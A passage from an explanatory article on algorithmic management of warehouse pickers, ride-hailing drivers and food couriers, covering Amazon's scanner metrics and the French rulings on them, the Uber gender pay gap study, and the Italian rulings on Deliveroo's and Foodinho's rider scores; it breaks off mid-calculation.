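The software mainly needs the item and the shelf for routing. It subtracts one novel from the stock on B11 and marks the lamp as ready for packing. The picker is now at F40, so the software can look for another item nearby.

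A productivity record requires the time of each scan and the picker's employee number. The first three scans are 16 seconds apart, a pace of 225 items an hour. A 12-minute gap follows, which a program can add to the picker's other pauses.

An employer that installs scanners to track its stock also gets the timings of picking tasks at almost no extra cost. The law firm BCLP explains that workers in Amazon's French warehouses used scanners to identify themselves and receive instructions, and that the company used the scanner data to calculate their hourly rates and idle time.

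### Long paths, bulky goods and the hourly rate

A picker's hourly rate depends heavily on where the software sends her. Suppose she needs 8 seconds to find and scan an item and walks 1.25 metres a second. If the items on her path are 10 metres apart, each takes 16 seconds and she picks 225 an hour. If they are 25 metres apart, each takes 28 seconds and she picks 129. With a target of 200 an hour, she would miss it by more than a third on the second path despite working as hard as she did on the first, where she met it.

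In the online discussions that Cheon and Erickson read, Amazon workers put the usual rate for new pickers at more than 200 items an hour and the peak-season rate at 420. That leaves under 18 seconds per item for a new picker and under 9 at peak, which is possible only where pickers hardly have to walk. These figures don't come from company documents, and they may well differ between warehouses.

An item's size also affects the rate. One worker interviewed said that picking a lot of chocolate bars really boosted her rate, which left her more time for popcorn machines. Another complained that Amazon's rate tracking was surprisingly crude for such a complicated operation because it applied the same measures to easy and difficult items.

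The software's own instructions can also slow workers down. At Cainiao, workers deviated from the packing instructions on more than 5.8 percent of packages, usually by taking a larger box. Switching boxes slowed packing. If a worker switched because the items would not fit comfortably, the delay would still appear as hers in a simple time record.

The scan log at least contains the evidence needed to correct such errors. One interviewee said it could show that people picking from a particular aisle were 10 percent slower. The engineers at Allied had no comparable way to find out which jobs had tight rates. But somebody has to compare the aisles before comparing the workers, and a screen that shows only each person's items per hour doesn't encourage this.

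### Rates and tricks at Amazon's American warehouses

Cheon and Erickson's evidence comes from 16 interviews with workers at 16 warehouses in 12 states, and from three online communities that Cheon observed between 2020 and 2022. She recruited all the interviewees through those communities, and none was a manager, so the study is good evidence of what can happen to workers, but not of how often it happens. Some of the practices may have changed since.

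Workers who did not "make rate" risked discipline, including dismissal. One said 99.6 percent of the target still counted as underperforming if the manager saw no excuse for it. The same worker said the calculation included break time. If so, a picker with a target of 200 an hour would have to pick about 211 an hour while working to meet it on a ten-hour shift with two 15-minute breaks.

The log also made some work look like idleness. Workers who trained colleagues or moved empty containers had few items to scan, so they or their managers had to enter a code by hand for what they were doing. Equipment failures also left gaps in the log. If a worker had no recorded activity for more than about three to five minutes, the system counted the gap as "time off task" and she had to explain it to a manager. According to one interviewee, more than two hours of time off task meant immediate dismissal.

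This gave managers a lot of power over the records. After the system wrongly logged an hour that one worker had worked as a break, she said she was lucky to have a decent relationship with management, because others could get into trouble for the same error. At Allied, an operator's friends could help him get a better job. In the warehouses, software assigned the items, but a friendly manager could still help by believing a worker's explanation.

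Managers and their assistants also influenced who did the picking. A worker who had helped to run the picking process said she tried to vary people's tasks so that nobody picked all day, but when there was a lot to do she sometimes forgot and sent someone picking for ten hours. In those cases she assigned the person to picking, and the software chose each item they picked.

Workers used various tricks to improve their figures:

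- A picker who got a path with widely spaced items could log out for five minutes. The software then gave the path to a colleague, and the picker would probably get a better one.
- A worker with a printer on her cart could print the barcodes for items and shelves and scan them on the spot, without walking to each shelf in turn.
- A worker putting away ten identical books could scan one of them ten times in a row and then shelve them all in a pile.

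Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks to the game of "making out" that Burawoy described. Most of the tricks also help the employer, because the work still gets done, often faster. However, an operator at Allied could earn extra money by playing well, whereas the Amazon workers in this study mostly hoped for a safe rate or a slightly longer break.

The tricks make the records a worse guide to ability, much as hidden surpluses did at Allied. Logging out to avoid a bad path also harms the colleague who inherits it. If a picker at 129 items an hour gets rid of her path this way, her rate rises and her colleague's falls, so a manager who ranked the two by rate would be rewarding her for knowing the trick.

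Allied's operators could discuss their jobs with each other, but the Amazon workers rarely had time to talk and mostly learned about the system from strangers online. Cheon and Erickson found little organised resistance, although they note that Amazon closely watched attempts to form unions.

### Amazon's case for its French indicators

A dispute in France tested how much of this measurement an employer needs to run a warehouse. In November 2019 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, inspected Amazon warehouses in Lauwin-Planque and Montélimar. The two sites together had 2,714 employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers. On 27 December 2023 the CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique, the company's French warehouse business, 32 million euros. Part of the fine was for video surveillance and a failure to inform temporary workers properly, but most of the case was about the scanners.

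CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes three indicators that the regulator considered illegal. "Stow Machine Gun" signalled an error if a worker scanned two items less than 1.25 seconds apart while putting them away. "Idle time" signalled scanner inactivity of ten minutes or more, and "latency under ten minutes" covered interruptions of between one and ten minutes. The 12-minute gap in the invented log would have counted as idle time.

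According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal analysis of the decision, Amazon argued that it needed these signals to keep goods moving safely and without mistakes. The company reasoned that a worker who stored an item in under 1.25 seconds had probably skipped a step, and might have put the item in the wrong place or handled it unsafely. It said idle time usually meant a technical problem, an employee who needed help with the task, or an excessive break. It wanted to record the shorter interruptions around the start and end of shifts and breaks because supervisors could not personally check whether thousands of people were at their stations.

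The argument about errors is convincing but limited. A 1.25-second signal might catch the trick with the ten books, which leaves the stock records wrong if the worker has miscounted. The argument about idle time is less clear-cut. A jammed conveyor, a confused newcomer and a long break all produce the same gap in the log, so a supervisor has to ask what happened, and the question may be an offer of help or the start of a disciplinary case. Checking who is back at their station is more supervision than routing, even if absences slow the flow of goods.

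Amazon also used the data to decide who did which kind of work. It could move employees who were not keeping pace to other tasks during a shift, and it planned teams according to which tasks each employee had mastered. Whether a worker was assigned to picking at all could therefore depend on her past performance, even if the scanner chose her next item by location.

### What the authority accepted and rejected

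The CNIL accepted that Amazon's tight deadlines could justify using scanners. It also accepted that supervisors could use real-time data to notice when someone was having difficulty, or to find people to reassign when orders surged. It considered weekly statistics for each employee sufficient for planning work, assessment and training.

The CNIL based its objections on two requirements of EU data protection law. The first is a lawful reason for collecting personal data. Amazon relied on its legitimate interests as a business, but the CNIL held that the three indicators were too intrusive, since workers might have to justify even a very short pause. The second is data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping no more data than the purpose needs. Amazon kept all the scan data and the resulting statistics for 31 days, and supervisors could look them up. For a picker who scans 200 items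 an hour, seven hours a day, those records could contain about 30,000 timed actions.

According to Wolters Kluwer, Amazon sent employees an "awareness letter" if these records showed too much idle time or a drop in weekly performance of more than 10 percent from the week before. The letter was meant to start a conversation about retraining, but the CNIL noted that disciplinary sanctions did follow such letters.

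A change in tasks alone could take a worker across the 10 percent line. A picker who averages 150 items an hour might spend one day of a five-day week on bulky goods, which she can pick at only 60 an hour. Her weekly average would fall to (4 × 150 + 60) / 5 = 132, a drop of 12 percent. Unless the company allowed for the kind of item, she could get a letter because of where the software or a supervisor had sent her.

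### The appeal

Amazon appealed in March 2024, according to Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* (2024). On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reduced the fine to 15 million euros. ACA-Europe's digest of court rulings, *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), reports that the indicators were lawful, but that keeping them all for 31 days, for various purposes and without distinguishing between them, was not.

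| Practice | CNIL, 2023 | Conseil d'État, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal for items stored within 1.25 seconds | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Signal for ten minutes or more without a scan | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Signal for shorter interruptions | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Keeping all indicators for 31 days | Unlawful | Unlawful |

According to the trade news site PPC Land, the court reasoned that the 1.25-second signal pointed to possible errors and did not force anyone to work at a certain speed. It also reasoned that the idle-time signal appeared only after more than ten consecutive minutes and did not govern the breaks workers were legally entitled to. The court understood the signal for shorter interruptions as covering only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks. The CNIL had described it as monitoring any short pause during a direct task such as picking or packing, which may explain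 part of the disagreement.

Amazon lost on retention because it could not show why it needed each indicator for the full 31 days. The court called this serious negligence, given how much data the company had stored.

SecurityWeek reported that Amazon had promised three changes during the CNIL's case: switching off the speed signal, raising the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30, and keeping the data for only seven days. The ruling upholds the objection to long retention but removes the legal pressure to make the other two changes.

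### How long routing needs a name

The court's distinction is useful because routing and evaluation need scan data for very different lengths of time. To choose the next item, the software needs a picker's position only until her next scan. Moving people between tasks during a rush requires perhaps a few hours of data. Finding a misplaced item may require older records, but which item and shelf were scanned matters more than how many seconds the worker took. A company that keeps every timing under the worker's name for a month is probably using them for more than routing.

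Keeping time records also affects how people interpret a pause. Twelve minutes without a scan one morning may be due to a jammed conveyor, but if the records show a dozen such gaps in a month, they look like a pattern, and by then neither the worker nor her supervisor may remember the conveyor. The records can then become evidence against her even if no one has changed the router.

However, deleting scans quickly does not prevent evaluation or same-day discipline. An employer that deletes each scan after a week could still keep 52 weekly averages a year, and the CNIL accepted weekly statistics as a basis for assessing people. The American workers had to account for gaps during their shifts, and the CNIL found that constant measurement put people under pressure even before anyone reviewed the month's data. Such systematic tracking could also fall under the AI Act's separate ground for monitoring.

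Deleting the detailed scans can even hurt a worker. If the company keeps only the average of 132, the picker who spent a day on bulky goods cannot show why it fell. Before deleting the scans, the company could calculate an expected rate for the same tasks, as a call centre can for a worker's mix of calls. If people normally pick 150 ordinary items or 60 bulky ones an hour, her expected average is also 132, so keeping two numbers per worker per week would be enough to show that she worked at the normal rate.

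### The same lists from a person and from a machine

Workers may also trust software that hands out picking tasks more than a person who does so, an advantage that disputes over surveillance tend to obscure. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) tested this at an Alibaba warehouse in China. Pickers there earned an hourly wage and worked through lists of about 20 items. They had previously taken these lists from a pile on a table.

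The experiment lasted 15 days in 2019 and involved 50 workers. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to get their lists by scanning a barcode, apparently from an algorithm. The other half got theirs from a human distributor, who secretly followed the same algorithm, according to Olin Blog, a publication of Washington University's business school. Both groups then saw their lists on the same kind of device and picked in the same way.

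Workers who got their lists from the machine rated the process fairer by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average worker in this group would have rated it fairer than about 83 percent of the other group did. They also picked 17.9 percent more efficiently, or 15.6 percent after the researchers accounted for workers' demographics, time of day and workload. The data covered 4,486 lists. The difference lasted beyond the first day, when the machine was still a novelty.

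UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* also reports that the gains were largest among workers who cared most about fairness. A second field experiment with different workers had similar results. In online experiments, Americans who imagined themselves as pickers also thought assignment by algorithm was fairer. Fifty workers is a small sample for such a large effect, but the replication makes it less likely that the effect was due to chance.

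Since both groups got their lists by the same rule, the difference cannot have come from fairer tasks. McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* attributes it to workers' belief in a fair procedure. That makes sense, because a picker who gets a bad list from a person can wonder whether the person dislikes her. At Allied, that suspicion would sometimes have been right. A content-based router removes this worry, which is a benefit of separating tasks from workers.

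But workers could hold this belief even if the task mix were unfair. If the Alibaba software had kept sending the same few people to distant shelves, they might still have trusted it, since each picker saw only her own lists. The experiment also did not test whether later ratings were accurate or whether workers considered them fair. Workers could think it fair for software to give them a long path but unfair for a manager to then compare their speed with that of someone on a short one.

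The productivity result shows how easily such a comparison can mislead. Suppose two teams of equally able pickers work from the same lists, but one team gets them from a machine and averages 116 items an hour, while the other gets them from a person and averages 100. A manager who looked only at the scan log would conclude that the first team had better workers. Researchers could test whether managers' later ratings allow for walking distance by randomly assigning pickers long and short paths and showing managers the resulting rates.

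## Ride-hailing: trips matched by distance and the gender pay gap

Ride-hailing apps connect passengers with nearby drivers. A driver's distance from a passenger can be more closely related to who the driver is than the distance between shelves is to who a warehouse picker is, though both can make a worker look slow. Drivers choose where to wait and tend to stay near home, and men and women live in somewhat different places. Location is therefore a feature correlated with sex, so an app can give men and women different trips without using their sex. A large study of Uber drivers shows how much this affects their pay.

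### How the app matches drivers and pays them

According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, Uber's "batched matching" system groups the closest drivers and passengers and then looks for the best matches within the group. Suppose Maria is two minutes from one passenger and three from another, while Tom is four minutes from the first and nine from the second. An app that sent the nearest free driver to each passenger in turn would send Maria to the first and Tom to the second, for a total wait of 11 minutes. An app that considered both passengers together could send Tom to the first and Maria to the second, reducing the total wait to seven minutes.

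If two drivers swapped locations, they would swap passengers too, so matching by distance is content-based. The European Commission's draft guidelines also treat distance as a generally acceptable criterion.

At the time of the study, pay also depended on the trip. In 2017, Uber used the same formula for every driver in Chicago: $1.70 per trip, plus 20 cents a minute and 95 cents a mile (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2018, *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*). When many people wanted rides and few drivers were free, Uber multiplied the total by a "surge" factor.

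The pay formula nevertheless rewarded speed. Suppose Tom waits eight minutes for a request, then drives half a mile to the passenger and takes her five miles, averaging 20 miles an hour. He earns $9.45 for 24.5 minutes of work, or $23.14 an hour. If Maria averages 19 miles an hour, she earns $9.61 for the same trip because it takes longer. But she works 25.4 minutes, so she makes $22.72 an hour.

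### A 7 percent gap

The study covers 1.87 million people who drove for Uber's two basic services in the United States between January 2015 and March 2017. About 27 percent were women. Men earned nearly 50 percent more a week, mostly because they drove an average of 18 hours, compared with 13 for women. Men also earned more per hour, $21.28 compared with $20.04, before Uber's fee and the cost of running a car. Among drivers in the same city, the hourly gap was about 7 percent.

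Passengers do not seem to have caused the gender pay gap. They rated male and female drivers about equally, and adjusting for cancelled trips did not change the gap.

The researchers then used data from 120,223 Chicago drivers to look for the causes. The gap there was 3.6 percent, lower than the national figure partly because the analysis counted every hour of driving equally, which gives more weight to people who drive a lot.

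### Splitting the gap into parts

A simple way to explain a pay gap is to compare men and women who are alike in some respect, such as experience, and see how much of the gap remains. When researchers adjust for several factors in turn, the amount each one explains depends on the order. Adjusting for experience first shrank the Chicago gap by 2.2 percentage points, but adjusting for it last, after speed, place and time, shrank the gap by only 1.2 points, because experienced drivers also work in different places.

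Cook and colleagues therefore used a method from the economist Jonah Gelbach that does not depend on the order. They first estimated how all the factors together affect pay. The contribution of each factor is then

(average difference between men and women) × (effect on pay when the other factors are equal).

In early 2017, male drivers in Chicago averaged 19.5 miles an hour and female drivers 18.8, a difference of about 4 percent. Driving 1 percent faster raised hourly pay by about 0.45 percent. The difference in speed therefore accounts for about 1.8 percentage points of the 3.6 percent pay gap, or about half. The researchers calculated 1.7 points using data from the whole period.

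| Factor | Share of the Chicago gap | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Driving speed | 48% | 1.7 |
| Experience | 36% | 1.3 |
| Where people drove | 28% | 1.0 |
| When people drove | −7% | −0.2 |

The minus sign means women's choice of hours slightly reduced the gap. The shares add up to 105 percent because, after all adjustments, women earned 0.2 percent more than men, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

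Drivers with more than 2,500 trips earned about 14 percent more per hour than those in their first 100. They had learned where and when to drive, and which requests to turn down. Men and women learned equally fast per trip, but men made more trips a week and were less likely to quit.

Matching by distance directly affects only the part of the gap that comes from location, which was about one percentage point in Chicago, or 20 cents an hour. Experience adds a little to this because drivers learn, among other things, where to wait. Trips also differed little between men and women. Both waited 8.2 minutes on average, and women's trips were 3 percent shorter, with very slightly lower surge rates.

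Location explained 28 percent of the gender pay gap in Chicago but only 2 percent in San Francisco, while in Houston driving speed alone explained nearly all of it. The same matching rule can therefore have quite different effects in different cities, depending on where drivers live and where the well-paid trips start.

### Choices and constraints

Cook and colleagues conclude that neither the matching nor the pay formula discriminated. A man and a woman with the same experience who drove at the same speed, in the same area and at the same time earned almost the same amount. The data rule out a remaining gap of more than 0.6 percentage points in either direction. *The Uber Pay Gap*, a 2018 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, summarised this as "It's not discrimination".

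Even if all these numbers are correct, the rule may not be neutral. If Uber had paid drivers by height, adjusting for height would also have made much of the gap disappear, but few people would call such a rule fair. The decomposition shows which differences the formula rewards, but not whether it should reward them or why men and women differ in the first place.

Safety is the clearest example. In a second calculation, limited to trips within the City of Chicago, the researchers replaced drivers' locations with their home areas and with the crime and number of bars where trips began. Home areas explained 20 percent of the gap, and crime and bars explained 29 percent. Women drove more in high-crime areas because more of them lived there, but after accounting for home areas, the researchers found that women avoided places with more crime or bars. Bars seem to have mattered more for pay. By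 the study's estimates, hourly pay was about 5 percent higher in an area with twice as many liquor licences, while twice as much crime made almost no difference.

A woman driver who avoids bars at night because she is afraid of drunk passengers is making a choice that a man who feels safe there does not have to make. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that if such places are more dangerous for women, they earn less as a result, even though the formula is "gender blind".

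The analysis doesn't include whether drivers had children, so it cannot test how care duties affect the pay gap. With other factors equal, women did not earn less because of when in the week they drove. If care duties contribute to the gap, they are therefore more likely to do so by limiting mothers' experience than by keeping them from the best-paid hours. Someone who can drive only 13 hours a week takes longer to learn the job.

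The researchers' wording has moved a little towards this reading. The working paper refers mainly to "preferences", though a footnote describes these as choices people make within constraints that may differ for men and women. In the abstract of the journal version, Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021) refer to "preferences and constraints" over where to work.

Two of the five authors worked for Uber, and a third, John List, was a consultant for the company. These ties are a reason for caution, though outsiders could hardly have got such detailed data. UChicago News quoted List as saying that determining the "right" gap was complicated. He also thought that attempts to close the gap might be counterproductive, because the current system rewards experience.

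### Neutral rules with unequal results

When a neutral rule puts a protected group, such as women, at a particular disadvantage, American law calls it disparate impact and EU law calls it indirect discrimination. Neither requires an intention to discriminate. A formula that doesn't use sex is unlikely to be direct discrimination, which means treating drivers differently because of their sex, but it may still be indirect discrimination.

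EU law allows such a rule if the employer can show that it has a legitimate aim, is appropriate for achieving that aim, and is necessary (Hiessl 2022, *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*). American courts similarly consider whether the employer needs the practice and whether an alternative would do less harm. However, the main American law on job discrimination protects employees, and Uber treats its American drivers as independent contractors.

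Matching by distance would probably pass this test. Short waiting times are a legitimate aim, and it is hard to think of a way to achieve them without considering distance. Sending Maria to a passenger who is further away might get her a better fare, but the passenger would wait longer and Maria would drive further without pay.

The reward for speed is less clearly necessary, because it depends on the rates Uber chose. If Uber had paid 42 cents a minute and 28 cents a mile, with the same $1.70 per trip, Tom in the earlier example would earn $9.40 for his 24.5 minutes and Maria $9.73 for her 25.4. Both would make $23.02 an hour. If everyone's trips were like this one, the largest part of the Chicago gap would disappear without any change to the matching.

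Passengers might not like the result, since drivers would no longer earn more by getting them there sooner. Cook and colleagues point out that if Uber went further and paid only by the minute, drivers would have a reason to dawdle. A court would have to weigh these drawbacks against the size of the disadvantage and the risks of rewarding people for driving fast.

The Uber data can help with the first step of such a case by showing that women earned less and which parts of the formula account for the gap. But Cook and colleagues warn that the shares of the gap they assign to each factor are based on correlations, so making women drive 4 percent faster would not necessarily close half of it. The data also cannot show whether a 7 percent disadvantage is large enough to count in law, or why women avoided certain areas. To find out whether fear was the reason, someone would have to ask the drivers,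 or make some areas safer and see whether more women worked there.

### When pay varies from driver to driver

Even in 2017, not all of Uber's pay came from the common formula. Drivers in San Francisco could earn large bonuses for completing slightly more trips in a week than they had averaged over the previous month. Two drivers who completed the same trips could therefore earn different amounts because of their past trip counts. San Francisco had the largest gender pay gap, 9.8 percent, and 1.7 percentage points of it remained after all the adjustments. This remainder disappeared when the researchers left out the bonuses.

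Uber has since dropped the common formula in many places. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a campaign page for drivers, dates the change in the Netherlands, the UK and other European markets to 2020, when Uber began pricing each trip in advance. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes another change in London in early 2023, when the passenger's price and the driver's pay began to vary independently. Both now depend on the place, the time, the likelihood that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other factors that Uber has not disclosed.

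Binns and colleagues used European and British data protection law, which lets people request the data a company holds about them. Through this right, 258 British drivers obtained records of 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. In the year after the change:

- Hourly pay fell for most of the drivers, although a few earned more.
- Uber kept a larger share of the typical fare, and up to half on some trips.
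- Drivers spent more time waiting without pay.
- Past trips no longer helped them predict what a similar trip would pay.

The drivers were volunteers who had contacted an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have been unhappier with their pay than other drivers. Other things, such as the number of drivers, may also have changed that year. But the records came from Uber's own systems, which makes them much more reliable than drivers' recollections.

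The study does not show whether Uber offers two drivers different pay for the same trip at the same moment. The likelihood of a driver cancelling could be an average for the area or an estimate for the individual driver. If it is estimated for each driver, pay would depend on the driver's past behaviour and so would not be content-based, even if matching by distance still was.

Individually varied pay could also produce a gender gap that the older study's method would miss. Suppose Maria accepts nearly every trip because she has only three hours before she must collect her children, while Tom can refuse bad offers. An app that learns how readily each of them accepts trips might offer her $9 for a trip and him $11. She would earn less even if they had the same speed, experience and location, and even though the app used neither her sex nor her children as an input. Nobody has shown that Uber's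 software does this, and none of Binns and colleagues' four research questions covered differences between men and women.

The courts may soon provide more information. Booth (2026) reported in September, in *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*, that drivers had brought a case against Uber's pay system. The case covers drivers in seven countries, including the Netherlands and the UK, according to WIE International's summary of the summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*. The summons accuses Uber of using drivers' personal data to decide which trips they get and what those trips pay.

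The consultancy Oxera, working for the claimants, estimated that 48 percent of the Dutch drivers in its data earned less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the UK, it estimated that two thirds lost an average of £5,337. These estimates are preliminary, and one side paid for them. The foundation behind the case is also connected to the organisation that supplied the data to Binns and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not independent.

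### What the Amsterdam court decided about matching

The claimants rely on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). With some exceptions, it prohibits decisions that software makes alone if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. In three cases decided on 4 April 2023, two against Uber and one against the ride-hailing company Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered, among other issues, whether matching a driver with a passenger is significant enough.

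The drivers, most of them British, wanted the companies to explain their software. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) writes that the court limited the right to an explanation to decisions covered by Article 22, so it had to determine which processes significantly affected drivers. A lower court had found in 2021 that most did not, but the Court of Appeal disagreed (Hiessl).

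| Automated process | Significant in 2021? | Significant in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching drivers with passengers | No | Yes |
| Setting the price of a ride | No | Yes |
| Granting bonuses (Ola) | No | Yes |
| Temporarily blocking a driver suspected of fraud (Uber) | No | Yes |
| Imposing deductions and penalties (Ola) | Yes | Yes |
| Alerting staff to a possible safety problem (Ola) | No | No |

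The Court of Appeal's main reason was that these processes determine whether someone can make a living as a driver. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court as saying that the pricing system, because it applies to every passenger, makes "successive decisions, each with financial consequences". Each trip may be worth only $10, but a driver who makes 30 trips a week is subject to about 1,500 such decisions a year.

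The Commission's draft guidelines leave open whether many small task assignments can add up to a significant decision. The court's reasoning suggests they can, but it concerns a different law and does not bind anyone interpreting the AI Act.

The court accepted that software can seriously affect a person's income by assigning work, but it did not treat matching as an evaluation of drivers. According to Hiessl, it found profiling in only two situations, both involving suspected fraud: when Uber removed drivers from its platform, and when Ola quietly stopped offering them rides.

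The court ordered Uber and Ola to explain which factors their software considered and how much weight each had, in enough detail for drivers to understand the decisions. The companies could not withhold everything as a trade secret, but the court did not rule that automated matching was illegal. Uber responded that the rulings concerned only a few drivers in very specific circumstances. Six months later, a court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two dismissed drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

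Maria could learn from such an explanation whether her past cancellations affect her pay, but not whether women earn less, because that requires data on many drivers.

The largest penalty so far, almost €825 million, was for disciplining drivers. The Dutch data protection authority imposed it on Uber in August 2026, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). CNIL's *Automated decisions* explains that Uber had blocked drivers' accounts without any human involvement because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings, which are unrelated to a driver's distance from a passenger.

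### Reading earnings as merit

Matching by distance affects what drivers earn, but it ranks them only if someone treats their earnings or trip counts as a measure of how good they are. Cook and colleagues come close to this when they treat earnings as equivalent to productivity. For a single trip this is reasonable, since a driver's pay follows the fare closely. But a driver who drove the same way in an area with higher surge rates would count as more productive.

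Trip counts are even more misleading. Suppose a platform gave a "top driver" badge to everyone with 2,500 trips. At the average rates in the study, a man would reach this number in about 79 weeks and a woman in about 115. Yet women completed 1.70 trips per hour worked and men 1.75, so most of the 36-week difference would come from how many hours they drove.

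## Food delivery: orders, refusals and rider scores

Some food delivery platforms have gone further than a badge for trip counts, by turning couriers' records into scores that decide who can book the next shift. The first assignment can still be neutral. Suppose a restaurant has a pizza to send out, and the software offers the order to Luca because he is the nearest free courier. Then:

1. Luca refuses the order, delivers it late or gets a complaint from the customer.
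2. The app records this under his name.
3. A program turns his recent records into a score.
4. The score determines when he can book next week's shifts.
5. His shifts determine when and where he is free, and so which orders are near him.

Up to the third step, the software may still assign every order by content alone, although the score already ranks Luca against his colleagues. At the fourth step, the software still sends each order to the nearest free courier, but Luca's past conduct now affects whether he counts as free.

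### How Deliveroo ranked its riders

Deliveroo used a system like this in Italy until November 2020. Three local trade unions challenged it, and a court in Bologna declared it discriminatory on 31 December 2020. The ruling, Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021), describes how it worked.

Riders could log in whenever their zone had a free place, or book sessions in advance through a calendar that opened every Monday. The 15 percent of riders with the best scores could book from 11 a.m., the next 25 percent from 3 p.m. and everyone else from 5 p.m. Later groups could choose only from the sessions earlier groups had left.

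The score had two parts, reliability and participation, both calculated over the last 14 days that counted as worked. Reliability depended on how often a rider missed a session he had booked. To attend a session, he had to log in from inside the delivery zone within 15 minutes of the start. Participation depended on how often he was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday, when most people order food.

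Antonio Prisco, a rider who had been in all three groups, testified that he could book up to 40 hours a week in the first, 13 to 17 in the second and one or two in the third. If all riders had booked these hours for their group, the top 15% would have had more than half of the total. These are one rider's estimates, but Deliveroo's witness agreed that the first group had more choice.

Small changes in the score could matter a great deal. Prisco said that a late cancellation had lowered his reliability from 86 to 81 percent and moved him from the second group to the third. By his own figures, this lost him at least 11 hours of possible bookings a week. A low score may also have been hard to raise, because a rider who could book few weekend evenings had few chances to improve his participation. However, Deliveroo's witness thought that mornings were more likely to fill up than weekend evenings.

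### Why ignoring the reason was discrimination

Deliveroo's booking system used riders' behaviour, so it was never purely content-based, but it is still a good test of the related idea that a rule is fair if it ignores people's personal circumstances. The software recorded that a rider had missed a session but not why. A rider who had overslept lost as much as one who was ill, looking after a sick child or on strike.

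The unions called this "blindness" and the company called it "unconsciousness", as translated in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021). The judge held that it made the system potentially discriminatory, because it treated different situations in the same way. Striking means not working, so a rider who went on strike during a booked session would inevitably lose points. The judge therefore found indirect discrimination against riders who went on strike, whom Italian law protects under the heading of personal beliefs. She added that the same reasoning applied to illness, disability and caring for children.

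Deliveroo replied that a rider could log in and then refuse every order. But he would have to travel to the delivery zone to do so, which is hardly possible for someone ill in bed and defeats the purpose of a strike. He could also cancel in advance, but this would give the company time to replace him.

Deliveroo made two exceptions. If a rider had an accident that affected consecutive shifts, or if the system crashed, staff could use a program that simulated his attendance to preserve his score. The judge concluded that Deliveroo could consider the reason for an absence when it wanted to, and had chosen not to for strikes or illness.

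Considering the reasons for absences would also have had a drawback, because riders would have had to tell the company that they were ill, disabled or on strike. Few workers would want their scheduling software to store such facts. Deliveroo avoided this problem when it replaced the system shortly before the ruling. From 2 November 2020, a rider's statistics no longer affected when he could book, so the company had much less need to know why he had been absent. However, it gave up a way of discouraging riders from missing sessions they had booked, which can leave customers waiting.

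### Deliveroo's defence

Deliveroo argued that booking was optional and that self-employed riders were free to work or not. The judge accepted that riders could also log in without a booking, but found that bookings might take up most of the available places. Prisco said he had never found a free place.

The company also denied that cancelling a session before it began affected a rider's statistics. But according to its own website, if a rider cancelled less than 24 hours ahead, that day counted among the 14 used for the calculation and could lower his statistics. Deliveroo never explained the exact formula, and Purificato notes that this failure to provide evidence contributed to the outcome. Once the unions had presented facts that suggested discrimination, the company had to show that there was none or that it was justified.

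Deliveroo said its algorithm, Frank, only assigned orders and had nothing to do with bookings or statistics. Even if that was true, Frank could offer orders only to riders who were logged in, and the statistics helped determine who was logged in. An assignment program can therefore pass on the effects of another program's score even if it uses no personal data itself.

After the ruling, the company objected that the trial had not revealed "a single case of objective and real discrimination", according to DP Tribune's *Italian court rules against ‘discriminatory’ Deliveroo rider ranking algorithm*. The judge had not identified a rider who lost work because of a strike, but discrimination law does not require an identified victim. A union official also testified that riders were reluctant to strike because they feared losing future shifts. If so, the score affected even riders who never missed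 a session, by deterring them from striking.

The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and to publish the ruling on its website. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, also fined the company €2.5 million. JD Supra reports that the authority found Deliveroo was not transparent enough about its algorithms for assigning orders and booking shifts.

### Foodinho's excellence score

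Foodinho, which runs the delivery platform Glovo in Italy, had a similar system. Couriers booked time slots twice a week, and those with a higher "excellence score" got earlier access. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority's second decision on the company, lists the weights used in the score in Florence.

| Part of the score | What it measured | Weight |
|---|---|---|
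| Contribution | Orders delivered | 45% |
| Customer rating | Customers' feedback on the courier | 33% |
| High demand | Time worked in the six busiest hours of the week | 17% |
| No-shows | Booked slots without a check-in | 5% |

Each part ran from 0 to 5 and covered the last 28 days on which the courier had used the platform, with more weight on recent days.

Foodinho used different criteria to assign orders. It listed the pick-up and delivery points, the courier's vehicle and how far it could travel, other orders from the same shop, the phone's battery level and the cash the courier was carrying. None of these is a judgment of the courier, but the largest part of his score depended on the orders he was assigned this way.

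For example, suppose Luca and Sara each work 80 hours in the period and are equally fast. Sara waits near a cluster of restaurants and gets three short trips an hour, while Luca gets two longer ones. She delivers 240 orders and he delivers 160. If the lowest total in the city is 40 and the highest is 290, Sara's contribution is 4.0 and Luca's is 2.4. If both have a 4 in everything else, and recent days get no extra weight, their scores are:

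Sara: 0.45 × 4.0 + 0.55 × 4 = 4.0

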